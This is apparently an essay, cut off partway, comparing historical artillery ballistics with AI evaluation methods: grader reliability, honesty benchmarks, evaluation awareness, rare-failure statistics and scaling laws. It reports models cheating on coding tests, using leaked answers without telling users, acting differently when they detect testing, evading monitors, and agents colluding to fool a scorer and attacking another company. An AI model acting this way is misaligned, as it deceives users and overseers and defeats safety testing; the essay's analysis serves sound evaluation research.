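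Graders can agree closely when the question is narrower. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models go along with breaches of research integrity. Its two AI graders reached the same decision on 96.3% of 20,548 responses, with a kappa of 0.942. Three people labelled 1,000 of the responses, and kappa between any two of them ranged from 0.852 to 0.894. Agreement among the people and between the AI graders was lowest on prompts the paper classes as covert, where the AI graders' kappa fell to 0.846.

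An overall agreement score can also hide individual criteria that an AI grader marks badly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three AI graders with a human consensus on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Overall kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On individual criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion or failed to refer the person for help, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

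AI graders may also agree because they make the same mistakes. The two in *SciIntBench* agreed with each other more than any two of the people did, but this could mean either that they were more careful or that they shared errors. Suppose three graders each get 10% of answers wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of answers, but if they all fail on the same answers, the vote is wrong on 10%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight grading models from the Qwen3 and MiniMax families, therefore counts the correlation between graders' errors as part of their reliability, along with accuracy and resistance to bias. Robins had the same reason to value his second method, since damp powder could make the pressure calculation wrong without making the pendulum less accurate.

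Some grader errors are easy to measure and small. Anthropic asked Claude models to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, sometimes telling them that Claude had produced the transcript and sometimes that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told the transcript was Claude's, by 0.1 points out of 10.

Human checking helps, but people can also be misled. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming programming attempts that automatic graders had marked as cheating. The model's explanations of its solutions looked honest, so the graders seemed wrong. On closer inspection, the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the code, and the graders had been right.

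### What a test of honesty measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure, and it is separate from repeatability. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that uses numbers students can handle without a calculator. A model's score on it may be perfectly repeatable and still be weak evidence of how the model handles larger numbers.

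To find out how common such problems are, 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced a suitable benchmark, found by searching 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. Of the 445, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Alignment benchmarks, about 8% of the total, often had contested targets such as "harmlessness". Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

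These percentages are approximate, because chance-corrected agreement between two experts reading the same paper averaged only 0.52. The review also predates the large audits that developers now run before a release. Definitions are probably still contested, though, because running a larger audit does not settle what "harmless" means.

Psychologists have a way to check a test of something they can't observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to language models. Tests of the same property should give related results (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to tests of other properties (discriminant validity). The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model:

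$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Suppose the score of model i on test j is x_ij = λ_j f_i + e_ij, where f_i is the model's unobserved honesty, λ_j is how strongly the test reflects honesty, and e_ij is error. If x and f are standardized and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. Two good tests with λ = 0.9 would correlate at 0.81, and two poor ones with λ = 0.3 at only 0.09. A high correlation doesn't prove that both tests measure honesty, since more capable models might do better on both for unrelated reasons, so researchers also need to compare them with tests of other things.

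Anthropic found in its audit that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models, but on MASK it had a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to cases where a developer had instructed the model to make false claims, for instance that the moon landing was faked. The model wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false, but it treated the request as low in harm and complied. Some people would call that dishonest, while others would compare it to an actor reading a script.

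In another test, Mythos 5.1 worked on programming tasks whose answers were already somewhere in the files. It used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. That rate was lower than Claude Opus 5's. It was also higher than Mythos 5's, but the sample was too small to establish that difference.

So whether this model is more honest than its predecessors depends on the test. Three results for one model can't provide the correlations that a factor model needs, but they suggest that "honesty" shouldn't be treated as a single quantity. Each result is more useful under a narrower name, such as "used a leaked answer without saying so", which leaves little room for dispute and describes a behaviour that a developer can work on directly.

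### Evaluation awareness

Robins's pendulum stopped the ball it measured but did not affect the speed at which the ball left the muzzle.

Unlike a cannonball, a language model can respond to being measured, because it receives the test as its input. The text may contain signs that it is a test, such as an unusually neat scenario or an obvious temptation, and training can lead a model to behave differently when those signs are present. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, which need not involve consciousness or a plan to deceive. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 worked together to fool the program that would score them, and attacked another company to learn how that program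 worked.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trace the term "evaluation awareness" to Needham and colleagues, who reported the phenomenon in 2025, and list several later teams that observed it. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

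The easiest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to count how often the model mentions it. By that count, awareness can fall from one model to the next. According to Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found such statements in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But the newer model may have been just as aware and mentioned it less often. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that awareness in Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized".

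Heidari and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in six models whose internals researchers can inspect. They recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences within the pairs to get a direction in the model's activity, then scored new prompts by how far along that direction the model's activity on them lay. At each model's best layer, the scores put a random test prompt and a random ordinary prompt in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet an AI grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to MASK prompts.

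Across prompts, the internal score was almost unrelated to the models' statements about testing. Pushing a model's internal activity towards the "evaluator" side did make some models mention testing more often, so the direction has some connection with what they write. But it may measure more than awareness, because the test prompts came from MASK and the ordinary ones from real conversations, and the two differ in subject and style as well as purpose. The grader may also have missed some statements, because the experimenters told it to choose the lower category when in doubt.

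### Does awareness change what models do?

A model's awareness that it is being tested harms the measurement only if the model behaves differently as a result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), working at OpenAI, made the most direct comparison of behaviour in tests and in real use in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied long tasks in which a model acting as an agent meets a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide what to do. They compared success rates in tests with those on similar decisions in real use.

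All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave well only when they detect a test. The reason seems to be the objective a model infers for the test. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right objective or a wrong one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

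Even if safety tests err on the cautious side now, that could change. If a model does better when it identifies a test's purpose, later models that do so more accurately will score higher without behaving any better in real use.

peralice found a hint of this in an experiment that took a couple of days. It used a programming environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs, and in 53% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the newer Fable 5.2, the same line cut the rate from 34% to 7%. This may look inconsistent with Hsu and Arnesen's result, but the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, and the models were different.

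On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task, and peralice judged that the two models exploited weak graders to a similar extent. Anyone who saw only the benchmark would have thought that cheating had fallen by two thirds. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the experiment with the added line covered only one environment.

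To study how awareness of being tested affects behavior, Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. A Claude-based investigator then compared those sentences with what Mythos 5.1 wrote. In some transcripts, the sentences described the situation as a test, and the model behaved well without mentioning this. In others, the sentences described a fake environment that was testing for refusals, and the model complied with the harmful request anyway. Awareness can therefore accompany either good or bad behavior. Monitoring had already flagged these transcripts as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

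Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for the newer Mythos 5.2, an AI grader judged from the internal readouts that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, just as a gunner who knew that wind had affected 43% of his shots could not correct his firing table without knowing the wind's strength and direction.

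There is also a limit that no amount of testing can overcome. Suppose models A and B behave identically whenever a certain cue is present and differ only when it is absent. If every test contains the cue, each result D is equally likely from either model, and by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The tests do not change the odds. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of argument formally. It covers both a model that accidentally depends on features of test prompts and one that uses them strategically, since the two look the same within the tests. The argument does not show that model B is likely, and it fails once some tests lack the cue. It implies that evaluators should work on making tests resemble real use rather than run more of the same tests.

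### Copying, rerunning and inspecting a model

AI researchers can also repeat their experiments and look inside what they study in ways that gunners could not. Robins could never fire exactly the same shot at his pendulum twice, since each charge of powder was slightly different. A researcher can run exact copies of a model a thousand times from the same point in a conversation, then change one sentence and run them a thousand times more. This makes experiments like peralice's possible, and if awareness does change behaviour, such experiments can measure by how much. Researchers can also record all of a model's internal activity, whereas nobody could look inside a cannonball in flight to find out why it was deflected. Whether researchers' interpretations of these recordings are dependable measurements needs its own evidence.

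Copying also allows more realistic tests. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes placing a new model in real conversations from a recent release, after removing details that could identify the users. These conversations should contain fewer signs of a test, because nobody wrote them as one. But the method depends on private data that OpenAI acknowledges outside evaluators generally can't see. An independent team may therefore be unable to repeat the measurement, whereas Robins's work was convincing partly because others could repeat it.

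Another proposal is to give models less information about testing. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that developers filter descriptions of particular evaluations and oversight methods out of the training data for potentially dangerous models. Cam says the case for this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument so far, and wants more experiments before formally recommending the filtering.

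Models may also become harder to inspect. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Copying a model largely solves the problem of repeating a test, but dealing with the model's awareness of being tested still depends on how realistic the tests are and how good the tools for examining its internals become.

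### How many clean trials bound a rare failure

Some failures matter even if they are very rare, and a test may not produce a single example. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

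The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 trials without a failure, p is 0.0998%, so the failure rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 trials would all succeed less than one time in twenty. One failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

A failure rate of 0.1% may not be low enough, since a service that handles a million conversations a day could still have up to 1,000 failures daily. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

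A test of ordinary size could easily miss rare bad behaviour. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. A behaviour with a 0.01% chance of appearing in each trial would have only about a one-in-three chance of appearing at all in 4,100 independent trials. Anthropic's audit should be more likely to catch such behaviour, because many of its scenarios deliberately invite bad behaviour and each investigation generally contains many conversations.

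The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios, each run 30 times, and the model either always fails in a scenario or never does. The reruns then add no information, so there are effectively only 100 trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 3%. Anthropic's 4,100 investigations come from about 2,100 instructions, so for a failure that depends mainly on the scenario, it is safer to use 2,100 as the number of trials.

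Grading errors also weaken the bound. If the grader catches only 60% of failures and reports none in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.17%. If it systematically misses one kind of failure, the trials put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

Finally, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Clean results in difficult scenarios may be stronger evidence than in ordinary ones, but only if the difficult scenarios include the circumstances that would cause a failure in real use. If a model misbehaves only when nothing suggests it is being tested, running three million trials instead of 3,000 might not reveal the problem.

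## The search for a law of air resistance

A pendulum or a chronograph measures the speed of a shot already fired. To calculate where other shots will land, a gunner also needs a drag law, which describes how quickly the air slows a shot at each speed. Jean-Louis Lombard, who taught Napoleon mathematics at the artillery school of Auxonne, wrote in 1797 that such a law would make the theory as perfect as anyone could want, unless it made the calculations too complicated. Pierre-Laurent de Villantroys, who translated Hutton into French, suspected that nobody would ever know the law, because the air kept changing and chemists kept finding new gases in it. Aubin reports both opinions. A century later the French navy had a law that worked well in practice, but nobody could derive it from physics.

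### Coste's test for an exponent

After Robins and Hutton had shown that resistance grows faster than the square of the speed, the simplest way to correct Newton's rule was to raise the exponent. Coste, in *Recherches balistiques sur les vitesses initiales*, assumed that the air slows a shot at a rate kvⁿ and looked for the value of n that would keep k constant. Aubin dates the book to 1832 but French library catalogues date it to 1823, so one of the dates may have two digits swapped.

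The calculation treats the path as a straight line. Over a short distance dx the shot's speed changes by dv, where v dv = −kvⁿ dx. If the shot has speed v₁ at one point and v₂ at another a distance x further on, adding up the changes gives, for any n except 2:

$$k = \frac{1}{(n-2)\,x}\left(\frac{1}{v_2^{\,n-2}} - \frac{1}{v_1^{\,n-2}}\right)$$

When n is 2, the result is instead:

$$k = \frac{1}{x}\ln\frac{v_1}{v_2}$$

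The experimenter measures the two speeds and the distance, chooses an exponent, and calculates k. He then repeats the calculation with the same exponent for shots at other speeds. If k changes with speed, the exponent is wrong.

The 24-pound pointed shot is a convenient example because Bashforth gives its speed at each of his screens. The table shows k for three 150-foot stretches of its flight, scaled so that the first value is 100.

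| Exponent n | 1,334 to 1,306 feet per second | 1,280 to 1,254 | 1,205 to 1,181 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 96.7 | 93.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 100.8 | 103.1 |
| 4 | 100 | 105.1 | 114.1 |

If resistance is assumed to vary with the square of the speed, k falls as the shot slows. If the cube is used instead, k rises slightly. An exponent of 2.7 keeps k constant to within half a per cent. Bashforth used the cube for most of this range of speeds, which is close enough for many purposes. But we can't tell from one shot, over a range of 150 feet per second, whether 2.7 would also work at 500 or 2,000 feet per second.

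Coste applied the test to Hutton's pendulum results for balls of one, three and six pounds. He found no single exponent that fit all three, so he published a law with an exponent of 2.3 and a coefficient that varied with size and weight. He knew the exponent was inaccurate for the larger balls. He also printed a table of coefficients that varied with speed, for anyone who preferred to keep the square law. Aubin finds this a peculiar law because it leaves the exponent undecided. He also notes that an error in one of Coste's equations carries through the rest of the derivation, so the exponents may not be exact.

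Hutton had summarized his results with an exponent of about 2.1, and without Coste's test there was little reason to prefer either man's figure over the other's. But the test could not show why a single exponent failed. Didion later observed that Hutton's pendulum gave relatively high resistances for the three- and six-pound balls, and he blamed the apparatus. Part of the difference that Coste included in his law may therefore have come from the pendulum twisting.

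### Choosing a law that people could calculate with

Guillaume Piobert, who taught at the artillery school in Metz, gave up looking for an exponent. In 1836 he proposed adding a second term to Newton's rule, so that resistance would grow as V² + BV³. Didion's trials at Metz in 1839 and 1840, with shot from 8 to 22 centimetres across, supported this form. For a ball of radius R, with speeds in metres per second, he eventually recommended:

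$$\rho = 0.027\,\pi R^2 V^2\,(1 + 0.0023V)$$

The bracketed term is 1.23 at 100 metres per second and 2.15 at 500, so resistance departs further from Newton's rule as the ball goes faster. The Metz trials alone gave 0.024 for the first number and Hutton's data gave 0.031, so 0.027 was a compromise. Didion thought the formula was safe to use for all round shot.

Nobody could solve the equations of motion with two terms in the law. Didion was content to calculate the path in short arcs, but the navy's officers at Gâvre wanted a formula. They got one from Alexandre-Hippolyte Piton-Bressant, who had joined the navy after the École polytechnique expelled him for bad conduct. He compared laws based on the square, cube and fourth power of the speed, and chose the fourth power because it fitted the measured ranges better and gave simpler results.

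The simplicity is easy to see for a fairly flat shot, whose speed is nearly all horizontal. If the air slows it at a rate Ku⁴, where u is its horizontal speed, then 1/u² increases by the same amount, 2K, over every metre. The height y at a distance x is then:

$$y = x\tan\alpha - \frac{g x^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{u_0^2} + \frac{2Kx}{3}\right)$$

Here α is the elevation and u₀ is the horizontal speed at the muzzle. Without K this is Galileo's parabola, and the air adds a single term. Suppose a shot starts at 400 metres per second and K is 7 × 10⁻⁹ in metres and seconds. To reach 1,000 metres, the gunner must raise the barrel to about 3.1°, compared with 1.8° if there were no air. An experimenter can also use the formula to calculate K from a measured range.

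The formula was adopted by the navy in 1850. The navy reported in its handbook that eighteen years of trials had shown K to be independent of muzzle velocity and elevation. But K still varied with the gun, projectile and powder charge. The variation with charge makes the claim about muzzle velocity hard to accept as stated, because the main effect of a bigger charge is a higher muzzle velocity.

Above about 12° even the handbook treated K as variable. The Commission plotted K against the range X and usually fitted a curve:

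$$10^{10}K = A + BX + CX^2$$

After Coste's test, it was natural to look for whatever the coefficient varied with. But range is the outcome a gunner wants to calculate, and it has no effect on the air. K probably changed with range because longer shots passed through different speeds and climbed at steeper angles. Hélie never tried to derive A, B and C from the elevation or the muzzle velocity, so each new gun needed new firings to find them. With three adjustable numbers, the curve could pass through any three measured values of K, much as Robert Anderson's straight stretch could match any two shots. Charbonnier later complained that every firing table stood alone, with no logical link to the others that officers could have used to check it.

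### Standard guns and rifled barrels

A coefficient measured with one gun applies to another only if the guns and their shot are alike. France standardised its artillery under the Gribeauval system of 1765 and reorganised it under the Valée system of 1827, after new calibres had complicated matters. Aubin links the second reform to the burst of ballistic research that followed in the 1830s. He shows only that the two occurred around the same time, but the connection is plausible because an experimenter using mixed calibres and patterns can't easily separate the effect of speed from differences between the guns.

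Rifling made projectiles fly more predictably. A round ball left a smooth barrel with an accidental spin and could curve in any direction. Spiral grooves in a rifled barrel gave every shell nearly the same spin, which kept it pointing forwards. The shell still drifted sideways, but consistently enough for ballisticians to allow for it. Since the shell no longer tumbled, engineers could give it a pointed nose, which cut air resistance by a factor of about 1.5. In Turin in 1846, Captain Giovanni Cavalli fired smooth and rifled guns under the same conditions and found that rifling raised the range from 2,700 to 4,000 metres in one comparison and from 3,000 to 4,200 in another.

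These improvements also made the old formulas obsolete. Coefficients for round balls did not apply to pointed shells, and the shells soon flew much faster than the shot from which the formulas had been derived. Between 1855 and the end of the 1880s, muzzle velocities in naval artillery doubled and the energy of the shot grew tenfold. Hélie's treatise of 1865 had to treat smoothbore and rifled guns in separate halves. For shells with conical noses he now found that resistance grew as v³, with a coefficient 2.5 times as large for flat-ended cylinders as for pointed shells. He limited his figures to shells of the same proportions. He wanted formulas that separated the causes affecting a shot's muzzle velocity, but doubted that anyone would agree to the long series of trials they required.

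### Five laws on one page

In 1874 the French army's experimental commission at Calais reviewed the state of artillery after the defeat by Prussia. Its report listed the laws of resistance that people had proposed for high speeds:

| Law | Attributed to |
|---|---|
| av² + bv⁴ | Euler, after Robins's experiments |
| av² + bv³ | Duchemin and Didion, after the Metz trials of 1840 |
| av² + bv⁴ | Saint-Robert |
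| av³ | the Metz trials of 1856–58 |
| av^(5/2) | Hélie |

The first and third lines are identical, which may be a copying error. The navy's own v⁴ and Hélie's v³ for pointed shells are missing. The commissioners asked whether ballistics was condemned to "perpetual empiricism".

Several laws could remain in use at once because each fitted the trials it was based on. If v³ and v^(5/2) laws agree at 400 metres per second, they differ by only about 5 per cent at 360 or 440, which could easily be lost in the scatter between shots. At 800 metres per second they differ by 41 per cent, so the choice between them began to matter in practice as guns became faster.

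### The change near the speed of sound

The Calais commissioners also discussed Bashforth's trials and similar ones by Maievski in Russia. In both, the resistance on pointed shells rose quite suddenly around the speed of sound, at 340 to 360 metres per second. An object moving slower than sound sends out pressure waves that begin to move the air ahead of it out of its way. As the object approaches the speed of sound, it catches up with these waves and the air piles up in a shock wave, which takes a lot of energy to maintain.

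Maievski gave up on finding one formula and used three. In his law of 1872, resistance followed av² + bv⁴ up to 280 metres per second, then v⁶ up to 360, then v² up to 510. The Calais commissioners objected that nobody had ever found evidence of such abrupt changes, and that the breaks between the formulas might come from the method of analysis. They recommended a thorough study of the physics of air resistance but refused to do it themselves.

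Bashforth complained that Maievski had taken his results. Maievski openly said he had used Bashforth's tables for large shells. Bashforth recalculated one of his 1868 tables from Maievski's law, which was supposedly based on both Russian and English data. He got his original figures back and concluded that the Russian firings had contributed nothing. He was defending his priority and may have been too harsh. Still, if Maievski's law rested largely on English data, its agreement with Bashforth's is weak evidence that either was right.

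The commissioners were partly right about the joins. Maievski started the final square law at 360 metres per second in 1872, but in 1883 he used trials by the German gunmaker Krupp to move the start to about 418. Bashforth also moved his boundaries as his data improved, and eventually decided that no simple expression would cover every speed. The real curve is steep near the speed of sound but has no corners, and the boundaries were convenient places to change exponents.

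Gossot's calculations at Gâvre in 1887 and 1888 used a law almost identical to Maievski's later one. To see what it implies, divide the resistance by v². Under Newton's rule the result would be the same at every speed. Where resistance grows as v³, it increases in proportion to the speed, and where resistance grows as v⁵, it increases as the cube of the speed. The pieces have to meet at each boundary, so the increases multiply:

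$$\frac{295}{240}\times\left(\frac{375}{295}\right)^{3}\times\frac{419}{375} \approx 2.82$$

| Speed (metres per second) | Resistance grows as | Resistance divided by v² at the top of the range (slow shells = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 240 | v² | 1 |
| 240 to 295 | v³ | 1.23 |
| 295 to 375 | v⁵ | 2.52 |
| 375 to 419 | v³ | 2.82 |
| above 419 | v² | 2.82 |

This is close to the factor of three that Robins claimed for fast shot, but the match is partly coincidence, because Robins fired round balls and Gossot's law is for pointed shells. Hutton was right that three was too high for round balls. Bashforth found that their coefficient of v² rose from 118.3 below 840 feet per second to 205.3 above 1,300, a factor of only 1.74.

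The shape of this curve also explains why experimenters looking for a single exponent had found so many different ones. No single power of the speed describes the whole curve, so any one exponent is an average over the speeds in the trials. Hutton's balls flew at 300 to 2,000 feet per second. With Bashforth's coefficients, the power of v that joins the two ends of that range is 2.3, which is the exponent Coste found for the lighter balls. From 500 to 1,500 feet per second, it is 2.5. For pointed shells under Gossot's law, it is 3.1 between 200 and 500 metres per second and 3.9 between 240 and 419. Experimenters could therefore find exponents from 2.3 to nearly 4 without measuring wrongly.

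### Separating the shell from its speed

Once the effect of speed was in a table, the remaining task was to account for differences between shells. For shells of the same shape, resistance grows with the square of the diameter d, while the weight w determines how much a given resistance slows the shell. The slowing at a given speed should therefore be proportional to d²/w. Doubling a shell's length and diameter while keeping its shape and material the same makes d² four times as great and w eight times as great, so the air slows it half as much.

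Bashforth used this rule to turn one shell's results into another's. A 7-inch shell with d²/w = 0.4164 slowed from 1,700 to 1,300 feet per second in 4,395 feet. A 10-inch shell with d²/w = 0.2424 should therefore take:

$$4395 \times \frac{0.4164}{0.2424} \approx 7550 \text{ feet}$$

In 1871 he published a general table for shells with d²/w = 1, from which a gunner could calculate the figures for any other shell of the same form. He later added multipliers for air density, nose shape and steadiness in flight. A flat nose needed a multiplier of 2.06 and a hemispherical one 1.38. The times he calculated with these multipliers matched his trials almost perfectly, but he acknowledged that he had taken the multipliers from those same trials.

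He had a better test in a 12-inch gun firing 714-pound shells. All his coefficients came from guns of 9 inches or less.

| Distance (yards) | Time of flight in the gun's range table (seconds) | Bashforth's calculation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.66 | 1.654 |
| 2,000 | 3.47 | 3.457 |
| 3,000 | 5.44 | 5.428 |
| 4,000 | 7.61 | 7.591 |

Bashforth picked this example to defend his work, and all the elevations were low. But the table covers a larger gun than any he had used, and the largest error is two hundredths of a second. This agreement is much stronger evidence for d²/w than another good fit to the original firings would have been.

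The rule does not cover shells of different shapes, and uncertainty about the effect of shape kept the experimenters in disagreement. A certain 10-inch shell would slow from 1,700 to 1,100 feet per second in 4,347 yards according to Bashforth's tables of 1889, and in 5,056 yards according to Krupp's of 1881. Bashforth thought Krupp's experiments were poor and accused the firm of copying his law with coefficients about 9 per cent lower. A sharper nose might explain some of the difference. Krupp's standard shell had a nose curved to a radius of two diameters, compared with one and a half for Bashforth's test shells, and Bashforth accepted that a more pointed shell would need a slightly lower coefficient.

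Some gunners reduced Bashforth's coefficients for another reason. Above an elevation of about 4°, shells from a 4-inch gun flew further than he had calculated, and assuming less air resistance would make the calculated ranges match. But Captain May of the Royal Navy noticed that when he chose coefficients to fit the range, the calculated time of flight was often too short. If lower resistance were the whole explanation, the same coefficients should have fitted both. May suggested that the air was lifting the shell like a kite. Bashforth agreed, and proposed correcting the elevation instead of the coefficients. Neither man had measured the lift, so this remained a conjecture, but the times of flight had shown that the coefficient was the wrong thing to adjust. At Gâvre, Hélie had let K vary with range, which hid whatever was missing from the formula.

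### The ballistic coefficient and the Gâvre function

The French gathered everything about the shell and the air into one number. Aubin gives the ballistic coefficient as:

$$c = \frac{i\,\Delta_0\,a^2}{p}$$

Here Δ₀ is the density of the air at the ground, a is the calibre, p is the weight of the projectile and i is a form factor for its shape. The ratio a²/p is Bashforth's d²/w in French notation. Hélie had found that resistance was proportional to sin γ for noses with an angle γ between 40° and 90°, so officers often took i as proportional to sin γ. By that rule, a 40° nose meets 64 per cent of the resistance of a 90° one. Every attempt to find a theoretical basis for the formula failed.

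A separate function accounted for speed. The table that Hélie and his colleague Pierre-Henry Hugoniot had published in 1884 stopped at 400 metres per second. In 1887 the navy adopted guns using smokeless powder, which fired shells much faster, and in 1893 the Gâvre Commission decided that it needed a new law. It distrusted foreign results because nobody was sure of the exact shape of the shells, so it relied on its own trials, in which it knew the nose angle of every shell. These gave thousands of results for shells of many calibres, with muzzle velocities from 400 to 1,200 metres per second.

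The result was the Gâvre function, a table of resistance at speeds from 0 to 1,200 metres per second. Eugène Gibert, an officer of the Commission, described it in internal reports in March and July 1896 and published a note on it in the navy's artillery journal in 1899. This probably explains why Aubin dates its adoption to 1896 in one history and to 1899 in another.

Others tried to express the table as a formula. The version by the Italian ballistician Francesco Siacci needed ten numerical constants, including an exponent of 10. Aubin compared a French version printed after the First World War with the table and found one coefficient wrong by a factor of about 3,500. Neither formula explained the physics of air resistance. In 1906 Charbonnier judged that the many attempts to find the physical law had produced nothing usable. Hugoniot had worked out an important part of the physics, the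 theory of shock waves, as an offshoot of his ballistic studies, but he died in 1887 at 36, and nobody at Gâvre turned the theory into a drag law.

Splitting resistance into one factor for the shell and another for its speed was also only approximate. If one number could describe a shape at every speed, the ratio between the resistances of two shapes would never change. At low speeds, Bashforth's round balls met about twice the resistance of pointed shot of the same diameter. But as speed increases, resistance divided by v² rises by a factor of 1.74 for balls and, by Gossot's law, 2.82 for pointed shells, which would bring the ratio down to about 1.2 at high speeds. Gibert likewise concluded that a form factor independent of speed was impossible. The Commission kept using the two factors because they worked well enough for pointed shells of similar shape, which were what the navy fired.

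Temperature was a less obvious omission. The function depends only on the shell's speed, but resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 331 metres per second at 0°C and 343 at 20°C. A shell moving at 340 metres per second is therefore supersonic at 0°C but not at 20°C. If the whole curve shifts with the speed of sound, Gossot's exponents imply that the shell meets about 11 per cent more resistance at 0°C than at 20°C, in addition to the effect of the denser air.

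## What can be predicted about training a neural network

A scaling law plays roughly the same role in deep learning that a drag law played in gunnery. Engineers use it to calculate how a training run will turn out before they pay for it. They have an advantage over the officers at Gâvre. As Simon and colleagues point out, engineers already know a network's equations of motion because they chose the rule that updates its weights.

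The loss is also easy to measure. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text that the model did not train on. Two teams that test the same model on the same text will get the same figure, but no one can guarantee such agreement for a test of honesty.

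Model size means the number of weights, but researchers do not all count the same ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works out how a skewed count affects a scaling law. If the recorded size grows only as the 0.9 power of the true size, a true exponent of 0.35 comes out as 0.35/0.9, or about 0.39. A difference in counting lay behind the best-known disagreement about scaling laws.

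### Predicting the loss of one model

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to their final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data.

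Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula and published corrected coefficients. We can use them to predict the loss of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test its conclusions. It has 70 billion weights and trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion in all:

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}} \approx 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974$$

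A loss of 1.974 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 14%. Most of the loss is the floor, E. Doubling the model's size would cut the second term to 0.064, and doubling the data would cut the third to 0.058. Either change would lower the total by less than 1%.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so either change would also double the cost. For a fixed budget, the formula gives the lowest loss when:

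$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

If the left side is larger, the engineers should build a bigger model and train it on less data. For Chinchilla, the two sides are 0.0283 and 0.0275, so the model was close to the best size for its compute budget.

The individual coefficients are much less certain than this arithmetic suggests. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B. Predictions can still be accurate because the errors in B and β are correlated and largely cancel each other.

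### Ten years' worth of corrections in six

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential scaling laws, concluding that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of computation. With ten times as much computation, the best model would be 5.4 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues later put the exponent near 0.5, so the same increase would mean a model 3.2 times as large and about 3.2 times as much data.

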